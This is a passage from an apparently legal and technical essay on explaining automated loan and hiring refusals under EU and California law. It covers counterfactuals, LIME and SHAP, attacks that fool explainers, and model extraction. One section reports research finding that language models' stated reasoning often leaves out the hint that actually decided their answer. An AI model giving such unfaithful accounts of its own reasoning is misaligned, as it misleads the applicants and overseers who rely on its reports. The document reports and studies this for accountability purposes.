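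*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) sorts counterfactuals into necessary and sufficient reasons. Necessary reasons are concise but may not exist, while sufficient reasons always exist but can be numerous. In the ordinary sense of these words, each of Lena's four changes is sufficient and none is necessary, so the bank can't present any of them as the reason for her refusal. If the pass mark were 60, she would need two changes, and any of the six possible pairs would be enough. Both kinds are generally too hard to compute in full, except in restricted settings such as models with only yes-or-no features.

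Even Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wrote that counterfactuals "do not attempt to convey the logic involved", though elsewhere they called them a minimal form of disclosure about that logic. They thought even this was more than the GDPR required. Since 2025, a one-sentence disclosure has probably not been enough. A court would be much more likely to accept a list of the data used with a variation for each item, which is close to what the Bayreuth court ordered.

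### How the technology "processed" the data

California's regulations contain nothing like paragraph 62. Their test is whether the consumer can understand how the technology processed her data. A counterfactual describes the output the software would have generated from different data. It shows Lena that the late payment could change the result, but it doesn't show how the software processed her income, address and credit lines by turning them into points.

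A lender could still argue that, since a business may choose its method, one well-chosen counterfactual gives an ordinary person the best understanding. This argument might succeed if the model is very simple. It would be safer to add which data the software used and whether each item helped or hurt the application, which would take two or three more lines.

The choice of counterfactual matters in California too, because one of the main uses of an explanation there is correcting inaccurate data. If the lender told Lena only that a higher income would have got her the loan, she would have no reason to check the late payment. If that record were wrong, it would count against her again the next time she applied.

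## Explaining opaque models after the fact

A counterfactual can show Lena what would have reversed her refusal, but not how the model used the rest of her data. For opaque models, lenders can show this with feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for how far it raised or lowered one person's score. The bank can read these numbers directly from Lena's scorecard, but if it replaced the scorecard with a thousand decision trees, it would need a separate method to estimate them. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, are widely used in finance, according to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a paper on credit-risk models.

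### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* The method needs nothing from the bank's model except its outputs. To explain Lena's refusal, the software takes four steps:

1. It makes several thousand altered copies of her file by adding random noise to the values.
2. It runs the bank's model on every copy and records the scores.
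3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to her real file.
4. It fits a linear model to the scores, using only a few features and matching the heavily weighted copies most closely.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model *g* with the lowest value of

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))², where π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²)

Here *f* is the bank's model, *x* is Lena's file, and the sum runs over all the altered copies *z*. *D* is the distance between a copy and her file, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a 1,000-tree model in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 copies.

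The choice of σ can change which reasons Lena gets. Suppose the bank applies LIME to her old scorecard, which gives 10 points for any income from €1,500 to €2,500. If only copies with incomes within about €300 of her €2,100 carry much weight, they all get the same points for income, so income has no effect in LIME's explanation. With a larger σ, copies with incomes below €1,500 and above €2,500 count too, and income becomes one of the reasons.

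Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that LIME's explanations are approximate. They wrote that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it fully describes the model, and that a model can be so irregular, even close to one case, that no linear explanation is faithful. They suggested measuring how well the simple model matches the original model's predictions on the altered copies and showing the user the result. Most of their examples were about helping developers. In one, a classifier sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject.

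### SHAP: dividing the score among the features

Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses Shapley values, which game theorists developed to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who contributed. SHAP uses them to calculate how much each of a person's features contributed to the difference between that person's score and the average score of a reference group.

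The calculation starts from the group's average, which is the best guess about an applicant when nothing is known about her. It then adds Lena's real values one at a time and records how much the expected score moves with each. In a complex model the size of each move depends on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order. For feature *i* out of *n* features, the result is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

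The sum runs over every set *S* of features that does not contain *i*, including the empty set. The term *v*(*S*) is the expected score when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

Suppose the bank's new model gives Lena 55 points unless she has both a late payment and at least three credit lines, in which case it gives 40. Applicants in the reference group have neither. If the calculation adds the late payment first, the score stays at 55, and the credit lines then take off 15. In the opposite order, the late payment takes off 15. SHAP averages the two orders and gives each feature −7.5.

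These numbers are exact, but Lena could easily misread them. She has 40 points and needs 50. Without the late payment she would have had 55, enough to pass. But if the bank writes that the late payment took 7.5 points off her score, she could conclude that a clean record would have left her at 47.5 and the bank would still have refused her. SHAP divides responsibility for a score among the features, and a feature's share need not equal the change in her score if that feature were different.

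Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the score among the features has all three of the following properties. The shares add up exactly to the difference from the average, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when its effect on the model's output rises. The proof leaves open which average to start from and how to estimate a score from only part of a person's data. Most models cannot run with features missing, so the software fills the gaps, typically with values from the reference group. The number of feature sets also doubles with each added feature, from 16 for four features to over a billion for 30. KernelSHAP, which works with any model, therefore samples the sets, while TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees.

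### The reference group

For a scorecard, SHAP reduces to a subtraction, because each feature's share is Lena's points minus the reference group's average points. The bank could compare her with everyone who applied this year or with the people it accepted last year. With invented averages, the results are:

| Feature | Lena | Average, all applicants | Her shortfall | Average, accepted applicants | Her shortfall |
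|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 10 | 12 | 2 | 19 | 9 |
| Late payments | 10 | 20 | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Years at address | 0 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Credit lines | 0 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

Income moves from the last reason to the second, although the scorecard and Lena's file are the same in both cases. If the bank gives two reasons in its letter, it will mention her credit lines in one case and her income in the other.

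Neither column is wrong, as with the two methods in the commentary on Regulation B. The comparison with accepted applicants is probably more useful to an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her, but neither the GDPR nor California's regulations prescribes a reference group. The bank could remove much of the ambiguity by naming the group in its letter.

Even with a fixed model and a fixed group, how the bank prepares the data for the explanation can change the ranking. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, using US census data and models that predict, for example, whether someone earns more than $50,000. For one person, SHAP ranked age as the most important feature. The researchers then sorted ages into twelve equal bands and replaced each age with its band's median, leaving the model unchanged. Age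 dropped to fifth, and its weight fell from 0.99 to 0.37.

When age ranked first in importance, grouping ages into bands often lowered it by three to five places. Merging white people with black people, or with Asian people, into one category could reduce the importance of race to almost nothing. The features' shares still added up to the model's result, so checking only the total would not reveal the change. Grouping ages into bands is a common step in data analysis, so it is hard to prove that a lender did it to hide something.

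### How close the estimates come

Researchers usually have no correct answer to compare with an explanation of an opaque model. They can instead test the explanation method on a model that people can read. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* did this in September 2026 with its explainable boosting machine, whose exact feature importances are known. The comparison used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

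KernelSHAP reached 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME stayed at about 0.63 regardless of the number of samples, so it put roughly four out of five pairs of features in the right order. LIME's list of the ten strongest features had an overlap score of 0.45 with the true ten, so about four of its ten were wrong. These figures are for importance across the whole dataset, and an explanation for one person could be more or less accurate.

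Explanations can also be unstable. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) scored the robustness of explanations for a neural network on several datasets, including bank data and home-equity credit data. LIME and SHAP both scored below 0.50, the paper's threshold for high instability. On a third dataset, LIME averaged about 18 out of 100 and SHAP about 14, while DeepLIFT, a method that traces contributions back through the network's layers, averaged 85. A lender could therefore get much more stable explanations by choosing a suitable method, though stable explanations can still be wrong.

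In practice, the choice of method can change the explanation. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had seen two methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One data scientist had received an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted towards granting it.

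The researchers then compared six explanation methods on four datasets, using measures such as whether two methods chose the same top features and put them in the same order. For a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit data, perhaps because it has 20 features and the defendant data has seven.

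In a separate online study, 14 participants said they encountered such disagreements at work. Seven chose between explanations by personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and two used a measure such as faithfulness. About a third of the reasons participants gave for choosing one conflicting explanation over another were that it fitted their intuition better. Intuition is a poor test of whether a model does something unexpected.

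### Explainers with opposing interests

Data scientists debugging their own model want the true explanation, but a bank that has refused a loan may prefer one that is hard to challenge. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) based their argument in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* on this difference. They identified four choices that let a company influence an explanation without lying: the explanation method, its settings, the exact form of the model, and the reference data.

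On one medical dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could give quite different reasons for the same prediction. On another, SHAP's explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from its explanations of the same type of classifier trained on random labels. Bordt and colleagues concluded that a complicated model generally has no unique true reason for a decision, so nobody can show that a company picked the wrong explanation.

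They also argued that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the company's explanations and test the model directly, for instance by checking whether it treats men and women differently. This is good advice for a regulator, but it does not help Lena, who cannot run the model and may have only the letter to go on. A court or regulator could still limit the bank's choices by setting the explanation method in advance. The Bayreuth court did something like this when it ordered a credit agency to state what the score would be without each item.

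Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a model can also be deliberately built to deceive both methods. LIME and SHAP run the model on files that no real person would have, such as one listing 2.4 credit lines, or one for a 20-year-old who has lived at the same address for 25 years. The researchers trained a detector to tell such files from real ones. They then built classifiers that decided only by race or sex when a file looked real, and by a harmless decoy feature when it looked artificial.

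| Data | Real basis of the decisions | Decoy ranked first by LIME | Decoy ranked first by SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 criminal defendants | Race | 100% | 84% |
| 1,994 US communities | Racial make-up | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | Sex | 91% | 85% |

The classifiers built to fool LIME gave every real test case the same result as the openly biased classifiers. Those built to fool SHAP matched the biased ones in only 75% to 91% of cases, and SHAP was harder to fool when the attack used two decoy features. But the attack does not require much skill, because the detector that distinguishes real cases from the synthetic ones generated by the explanation methods was an ordinary random forest.

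*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes a proof that a company can make an unfair model look fair even when its predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and does not inspect the model. The review also reports that, under certain assumptions, detecting such manipulation is computationally intractable in general.

Tests can still detect particular attacks. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues and scored the resulting explanations with AXE, a test that does not require knowing the true reasons for a decision. AXE always gave the correct explanation a better score than the manipulated ones. A regulator could use such a test to screen explanations, but a good score would not rule out a new kind of manipulation.

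### Reasons stated by a language model

A language model that ranks job applications can also write a paragraph explaining each ranking. The model generates this explanation in the same way as any other text, so it may not mention what determined the ranking. An employer might still send it to a rejected applicant because it reads like a recruiter's reasons.

Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasons reflect how it reached its answer by adding something to the input that changes the answer, then checking whether the reasons mention it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reports tests in which models saw sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose option A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

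*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, describes a similar test on models that write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers added hints about the answer to the questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

Both models are several generations old, and the questions were exam-style problems, so these percentages don't estimate how often a current hiring tool would misstate its reasons. They show that a plausible explanation can omit the deciding factor, and that a company has to test for this. The retail chain could run Marcus's CV twice, once with "certified lift-truck operator" and once with "forklift licence". If his score rose from 58 to 85, and the stated reason for the 58 was a lack of leadership experience,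 the chain would know that the reason was false or at least badly incomplete.

Attribution methods work less well on text. In tests by Krishna and colleagues on an older kind of text classifier, most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than one in ten of the top words. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that most techniques for studying the inside of a language model need direct access to its weights. A retailer that rents a proprietary model over the internet does not have that access. Orgad and colleagues add that interpretability research still lacks agreed standards for judging its results.

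Companies can also use a language model only to turn a scoring model's numbers into a readable letter. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* includes an audit of how faithful such explanations of credit risk are. This use is easier to control because a simple program can check the letter against the bank's records. If income lowered Lena's score by 2 points and the late payment lowered it by 10, the program can confirm that the letter has the right figures and does not list income as the main reason, though the letter can be no more accurate than those figures.

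### Whether an approximation is enough

The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data, which gives Rudin's criticism of post-hoc explanations legal force. The bank applied a thousand trees to Lena's file, not the linear model that LIME built to explain the result. On a strict reading, a letter based on the linear model describes the wrong calculation.

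CK's case supports this reading. As Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* points out, D&B had to explain the profile it had actually produced, so a plausible account of some other calculation would not have been enough.

The more permissive reading relies on the same judgment. The Court of Justice requires a concise and intelligible explanation, and nobody can explain a model made of a thousand decision trees that way without simplifying. The Court also suggested a counterfactual, as SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* highlights. That suggestion supports this reading too, because a counterfactual, like LIME and KernelSHAP, needs only the model's outputs.

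Loredan likewise assumes that controllers can explain deep learning models lawfully. She links the duty to explain to Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires controllers to build data protection into their systems from the start. Under her approach, controllers give a global explanation of the system before the decision and a local explanation of the individual result afterwards.

The Court has accepted that an explanation can leave things out, but nothing in the judgment suggests that it can misdescribe the model. This probably makes some uses of LIME and SHAP lawful and others not. Suppose LIME indicates that the late payment was Lena's main problem. The bank can rerun its real model without the late payment. If the score rises from 40 to 55, the bank can report that change as a fact about the model it applied. If the score hardly moves, the bank should not send a letter that gives the late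 payment as the main reason. With this check, the bank uses LIME only to find possible reasons.

An untested approximation is much harder to defend. Under the GDPR's accountability principle, the bank would have to show that the explanation was accurate. Good average accuracy would not be enough, because Lena is entitled to an explanation of her own refusal. Measuring the fit for each case, as Ribeiro and colleagues propose, would help, but no court has set a minimum fit.

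The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a similar position earlier, in its May 2022 circular on complex algorithms. It noted that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must still be able to validate those approximations, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. The California regulations contain no phrase like "actually applied", but an unfaithful explanation should fail there too, because a consumer given false reasons does not understand how the technology processed her data.

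### Self-learning systems

The Court of Justice had already expressed doubts about opaque software in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about the EU's Passenger Name Record Directive. The directive requires authorities to screen air passengers' booking data for links to terrorism and serious crime, partly by comparing it with "pre-determined criteria". A Belgian human rights group argued that the screening amounted to mass surveillance. The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

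In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), the EU Court of Justice held that the word "pre-determined" in the Passenger Name Record Directive rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. It added that because artificial intelligence is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged a particular passenger (paragraph 195). Using such systems could therefore deprive people of their right to an effective judicial remedy under Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

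Some commentators saw wider implications in the judgment. An article in the European Law Institute's newsletter (ELI, 2022) called it remarkable and described its passage on machine learning as a red line. The constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) discussed paragraph 195 alongside the Dutch data protection authority's doubts about profiling in decisions on short-term visas.

The ruling does not ban opaque credit models. It interprets one word in a directive about law enforcement, and its remarks on opacity are cautious. Most lenders also train and test a model, then leave it unchanged until staff approve a new version, so it does not rewrite its own criteria. A lender whose model adjusted itself every night to the latest repayments, without human review, would be closer to what the Court had in mind. That lender would also have to keep a copy of each night's version to be able to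 explain a refusal from the month before.

The concern about remedies is harder to limit to air travel, because the GDPR's right to an explanation also rests on the need to contest decisions. If the bank cannot find out why its model refused Lena, neither she nor a judge can assess the refusal properly. The Court has not adopted Selbst and Powles's view that lenders may not use such a model for these decisions, but its remarks about air passengers would support a claimant who argued for that view.

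## Trade secrets and other grounds for withholding an explanation

A company may be able to explain a refusal and still not want to, because it fears that rivals will copy its model or that applicants will learn to trick it. Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) invoked a trade secret when it declined to tell CK more about her credit score. Under EU Directive 2016/943, information is a trade secret if it meets three conditions:

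- people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot easily get it;
- it has commercial value because it is secret;
- whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The points on Ines's scorecard could qualify as trade secrets if the bank guards them and a rival would gain from seeing them. SCHUFA has published its new point table, so that table cannot qualify. It is also hard to see how Ines's own missed payment could be a secret that the bank keeps from her.

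### The Austrian rule and the Court's answer

Under Austria's data protection law, people generally had no right of access if granting it would compromise a business or trade secret of the controller or a third party. The Vienna court asked whether this was compatible with the GDPR, and in its 2025 judgment the Court of Justice held that it was not.

Under Recital 63 of the GDPR, access should not harm trade secrets or the copyright in software, but protecting them should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information". The Court concluded that access has to be weighed against these rights case by case, so a national legislature cannot fix the result in advance, as Austria had done.

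The Court also said that a controller that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person gets to see. The Court took this procedure from *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), a case about personal data as evidence in a civil lawsuit. There it had allowed a judge to inspect the data and pass on as much as the other side needed for an effective remedy.

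Suppose Ines's bank claims that its points are secret. The authority could look at the whole scorecard and order the bank to tell her that the missed payment lowered her score by 10 points, which she needs to know to contest the refusal. She has less need to know the points for features that barely affected her result. Often there should be no conflict between secrecy and explanation, since the Court does not require a controller to disclose a complex formula.

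### What remains for the person who never sees the material

The judgment leaves much of the procedure open, including whether the bank must approach the authority itself or can wait for Ines to complain. Waiting seems more likely in practice, because few banks will send the authority a file for every access request.

The Vienna court had also asked what rights a person must have when only the authority sees the material, and what she must receive if that material differs from what the company told her. The Court dealt with these questions together with several others and did not list any such rights. The trade secrets directive requires that at least one person from each side and their lawyers be able to see confidential documents in litigation. But this rule covers only lawsuits over the unlawful acquisition, use or disclosure of a trade secret, so Ines could not rely on it directly.

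The applicant does get an independent check, because the authority can demand all the information it needs from the bank. The authority's staff are bound to secrecy. In CK's case, an official with D&B's files could have seen whether the good score D&B sent her was the one behind the refusal. But the official could not have known whether CK's data were right, so people still need to see their own data even if the authority checks the calculation.

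The check can also take a long time. CK was still waiting for her explanation more than five years after a court ruled in her favour.

### California's exemption

California's rules have no such procedure. Under section 7222(c) of the CPPA's regulations, a business can leave trade secrets out of its explanation of the logic and the outcome. It can also withhold information if disclosing it would compromise the business's ability to protect personal data against security incidents, resist fraud and other illegal acts, or keep people physically safe.

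California's Civil Code, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defines trade secrets to include formulas, programs and methods that have "independent economic value, actual or potential" because others do not know them, and that the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. The EU's test is similar, and a scorecard could qualify under either.

The lender must always tell Ines the specific purpose for which it used the technology on her, that it may not retaliate against her for using her privacy rights, and how to use her other rights. This information is never exempt, but it would not help her understand the refusal.

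The law is less clear when a lender cannot explain the logic at all without revealing a secret. On one reading, the lender may leave out the secret and give Ines whatever remains. On the other, the lender may leave out the secret but must still find some way to make her understand how the software used her data, since the exemption concerns only what the answer has to include. The second reading fits the statute better, because the legislature and the voters asked for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CPPA explained the exemption as a response to public comments and a protection against "public disclosure". That reason suits the notice, which has the same exemption and which anyone can read, better than it suits a letter to one verified person.

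The lender first decides what is secret, and no one has to review that decision. If the lender denies a request in whole or in part because of an exception to the CCPA, it must tell Ines the basis and disclose the rest. A lender could argue that a letter without the secrets is a complete answer, not a partial denial, and she might then never learn that something is missing. She can file a sworn complaint with the agency, but it must state facts that support each alleged violation, and the lender has those facts. The agency can also investigate or audit a business on its own initiative.

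In June 2025 Gedye and colleagues asked the agency to remove the trade-secret protections from both the notice and the right of access, but the agency kept them.

### Do explanations give away the model?

For a simple model they can, and sometimes a single explanation is enough. Write a linear score as *w*·*x*, where *x* is the list of a person's features and *w* the points per unit of each. With a threshold *t* and ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest counterfactual for a refused applicant is

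*x*′ = *x* + ((*t* − *w*·*x*) / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

The step from *x* to *x*′ is a multiple of *w* because a flat boundary separates accepted applicants from refused ones, and the shortest path from a point to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it. The direction of the step therefore reveals how the weights compare with each other. The step ends on the boundary, which fixes the boundary's position. The direction and the endpoint together determine the decision for every possible applicant.

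Ines is 8 points short. Suppose the bank searches only over income, in steps of €100, and debt, in steps of €500, with each step worth one point. The formula gives 4 steps of each, so the bank writes that she would have got the loan with an income of €2,800 and debts of €7,000. An outsider who knows the method can see that €100 more income counts as much as €500 less debt, and that 28 income steps minus 14 debt steps is just enough. Anyone who, like Ines, has one missed payment and three years in the job therefore needs a difference of at least 14. If they earn €3,000 and owe €9,000, their difference is 12, and the bank will refuse them.

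If the search covered all four features, one letter would reveal all four weights relative to each other. But that letter would have to mention a fraction of a missed payment, and no bank would send it to Ines. The scaled distance that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommended usually changes only one feature, so each letter reveals only one point on the boundary. Four refused applicants with sufficiently different data could still solve for the weights by comparing their letters.

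Researchers have copied more complex models too. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr and colleagues rebuilt the models behind commercial machine learning services by sending chosen inputs and using the returned scores. They needed 1,150 queries and no explanations to copy a decision tree trained on German credit data. Milli and colleagues showed in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019) that explanations speed this up. When a service also returned the gradient, which measures how strongly the output reacts to each input, they needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than with predictions alone.

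In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020), Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs trained a copy of a model on their queries and the counterfactuals the original returned. The copy's predictions closely matched the original's even when they could make only a few queries.

These attackers could ask about any invented person. A lender explains one real application to one identified applicant, so a rival would need hundreds of refused people to cooperate, or a comparison website that collected their letters. In a similar effort in Germany, the 2018 OpenSCHUFA campaign asked people to request their SCHUFA data and donate it, and journalists analysed more than 2,000 of the files. They found that SCHUFA rated some people with no negative entries as a higher risk, but they did not recover the formula. The files contained scores but not the points behind them, so the fuller letters that courts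 now order would make a second attempt easier.

A rival bank may also gain little from a copied formula. Its customers are different, so it would have to test the copied points on its own loans. It would need the same inputs too, and SCHUFA's records on tens of millions of people are much harder to copy than its twelve criteria. A company that sells only the formula would lose the most from copying. It may have no legal remedy, because EU and California law generally allow people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully.

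### What a readable model gives away

The bank's full letter to Ines lists her points, such as 24 for €2,400 of income, so anyone who guesses that the points are proportional can work out her entire scorecard. Lena's letter reveals slightly less about her banded scorecard. It contains eight of the eleven point values, the base and the pass mark, and one or two letters to other applicants could supply the rest. The same kind of letter about a model with a thousand trees would reveal very little to a rival.

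A lender that values secrecy has a reason to prefer an opaque model, even if a readable one is as accurate. Rudin also argued that a company can hardly charge much for a model as simple as the list of three rules her team had found. Those rules predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial tool that American courts use.

Regulators could make this worse by accepting secrecy claims more readily from companies with simple models. The Bayreuth court did the opposite. If the scorecard is additive, its order reveals every point that applied to the person. The court withheld only the mathematical derivation, and one could defend this because a person needs her own points but not the method that produced them.

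### Will people game the system?

A person can game the model only through a feature they can change, or appear to change, without becoming a safer borrower. Lena's four features differ a lot in this respect.

| Feature | Can she fake it? | If she really changes it, does her risk fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | Hardly; her lenders report them | Yes, if she starts paying on time |
| Monthly income | Yes if the bank takes her word, not easily if it checks her bank account | Yes |
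| Credit lines | No need; she can close one in days | Probably not much |
| Years at address | Perhaps, by giving an old address | Probably not |

If publishing the points led people to pay on time, the bank would benefit. The bank can check for false income, and applicants can guess without an explanation that a higher income helps. The worry about applicants gaming the score is justified for credit lines and addresses, which the bank uses because they happen to correlate with default. Once many applicants have closed a spare credit line to gain points, the bank either lends to more people who default or charges everyone more. But these are also the features whose use is hardest to justify to the person refused.

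California's fraud exemption would not cover most of this. A forged payslip is deceptive, whereas closing a credit line is neither deceptive nor illegal.

Secrecy has not prevented gaming either. In the 2000s, American companies sold people places as "authorised users" on strangers' credit cards with long, good payment histories. This raised the buyers' credit scores even though FICO's formula was secret. FICO changed the formula to limit the benefit.

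Still, disclosing a scoring formula can make it less reliable. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) examines the score Colombia used to decide who was poor enough for welfare programmes. After local officials received the formula, households began to cluster just on the eligible side of the cut-off, especially where mayoral elections were close. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment in Kenya with formulas that rewarded people for how they used their phones. People adapted to formulas they knew, and a formula that accounted for how easily people could change each habit held up better than a standard one.

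Canada publishes the full points formula of its Express Entry immigration system. A job offer used to be worth 50 or 200 points, and people sold fake offers. In March 2025 the government stopped giving points for job offers and left the rest of the formula public. Both the Colombian and the Canadian systems were vulnerable because they relied on information that somebody could falsify or buy.

SCHUFA's points have been public only since March 2026, and so far there is no sign that it has lost customers as a result. Most of the points depend on records that other companies supply or on the passage of time, so they are hard to fake. Consumers can still apply for fewer credit cards, or open one early and leave it unused. If that makes the score less predictive, defaults should rise among people with the same number of points, and SCHUFA will need a year or more of loan data to see it.

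## What explanations do for the people who receive them

An explanation could help Lena understand why the bank refused her, check the data behind the refusal, contest the decision, or do something that gets her a loan next time. Regulators tend to assume that understanding leads to the rest. According to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals*, the Dutch data protection authority treats an explanation as the practical means of using the rights to human intervention and to challenge a decision. The evidence that understanding leads to these other benefits is fairly good for checking data but weak for contesting decisions, although the Court of Justice derived the EU right mainly from the need to contest them.

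### Getting an answer

An explanation only helps people who receive one. The largest audits of privacy rights test simpler requests, such as a request for a copy of one's data, and companies often fail to meet even those. *Let My Data Go* (2026) reports that earlier studies of GDPR requests to popular websites and businesses found response rates between 55% and 93%. The paper itself audits how data brokers, which collect and sell data about people they have no direct dealings with, handle deletion and opt-out requests.

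*Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King et al., 2026) examined the 522 data brokers registered in California. In a random sample of 250, 43% made it impossible for people to use all their privacy rights, and 64% had at least one design feature that got in the way, such as several forms asking for the same personal details. Few people ask to see their data. Among brokers that published figures, the median broker received 7,037 deletion requests over a year, but only 10 requests to know what data it had collected.

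That gap is a bad sign for a right that people must make a request to use. Since August 2026, Californians have been able to get every registered data broker to delete their data by making a single request through a state platform, but California's rules on automated decisions provide no similar way to get explanations.

Persistence also matters when people request their data. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), five workers at the outsourcing companies Teleperformance and Sama requested their data under the GDPR. They ran into a broken link and a form that made them file separate requests for access and for a portable copy. The process took from November 2024 to March 2025 because the companies did not supply complete data on time. Working with researchers helped the workers keep going.

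In *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025), one Californian researcher sent access requests to 454 registered brokers, and 57% responded. Most brokers held no data on the researcher but still asked for personal details to verify the request, including details they had not collected before. Large consumer companies do better, but they still fall short. Pöhn and Gruschka (2025), in *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses*, compared major online services' responses to access requests in 2018 and 2023 and found that none met every requirement.

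A bank that has just refused Lena knows who she is, so it will probably answer her more reliably than a data broker would. But an explanation is harder to produce than a copy of her data, and these audits give no evidence that companies would be better at providing one.

*The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) collects disputes from across the EU that reached a court or regulator. Drawing on that work, Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that judges generally let companies disclose the categories of data and the main factors while withholding source code and exact parameters. Companies did not have to give people enough information to recalculate their own scores. In the Uber and Ola cases, the Amsterdam court thought the general weights of the factors were enough, and an Austrian court took a similar view.

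Metikoš and Ausloos first posted their study in August 2024, before the Court of Justice ruled for CK. Later orders in Bayreuth and Vienna required much more, so a claimant can probably get more now than the older cases suggest.

### Understanding the result

The best-known experiments on readable models are in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021). About 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some saw its formula and others saw only its output, and the model used either two features or eight. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output, which supports the case for short scorecards.

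Seeing the formula did not make people follow the model's predictions more closely, and it made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's large errors, such as an absurd price for a flat with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers suspected that the formula gave people too much to take in.

So Lena might be able to recompute her score of 40 without noticing that something is wrong with it. She does have advantages over the participants, though, because she has a loan at stake and knows things about herself that a volunteer doesn't know about a flat.

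Raw output from explanation software seems to help much less than a short formula. Górski reports that lawyers were unsure what to make of texts in which the passages that had most influenced a classifier were marked. Tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike anything they normally worked with. If trained professionals struggle with these explanations, a bank can hardly expect a borrower to understand them.

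People can also feel that they understand more than they do. For *Information That Matters* (2025), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues interviewed lay people about systems for employment prediction and health monitoring. Participants' confidence tended to rise after an explanation, but some felt that their understanding was incomplete and could not say why. When participants thought the risks were high, they particularly wanted to know why an organisation used the system.

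In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita and colleagues showed 267 people an imaginary loan decision. Explanations made them feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer.

Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, sees a danger here. People value being informed and heard even when it makes no difference to the outcome, and the company that writes the explanation has an interest in calming the applicant down. Metikoš adds that the GDPR gives a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. This goes too far, since the Court requires a true account, but most people can't check whether they got one.

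The feelings may still matter. *Enabling contestation* (2026), a dissertation on judges' use of AI, argues that contesting a decision respects people's dignity as well as correcting errors. But a letter that only makes Lena feel respected does not help her get a false record deleted.

### Checking the data

The strongest evidence that disclosure helps people comes from credit reports. The US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 consumers review their reports with a trained helper, in a study it reported to Congress in December 2012. About a quarter found an error that might matter, about a fifth got a report corrected, and for roughly 5% the correction moved their score into a better risk category.

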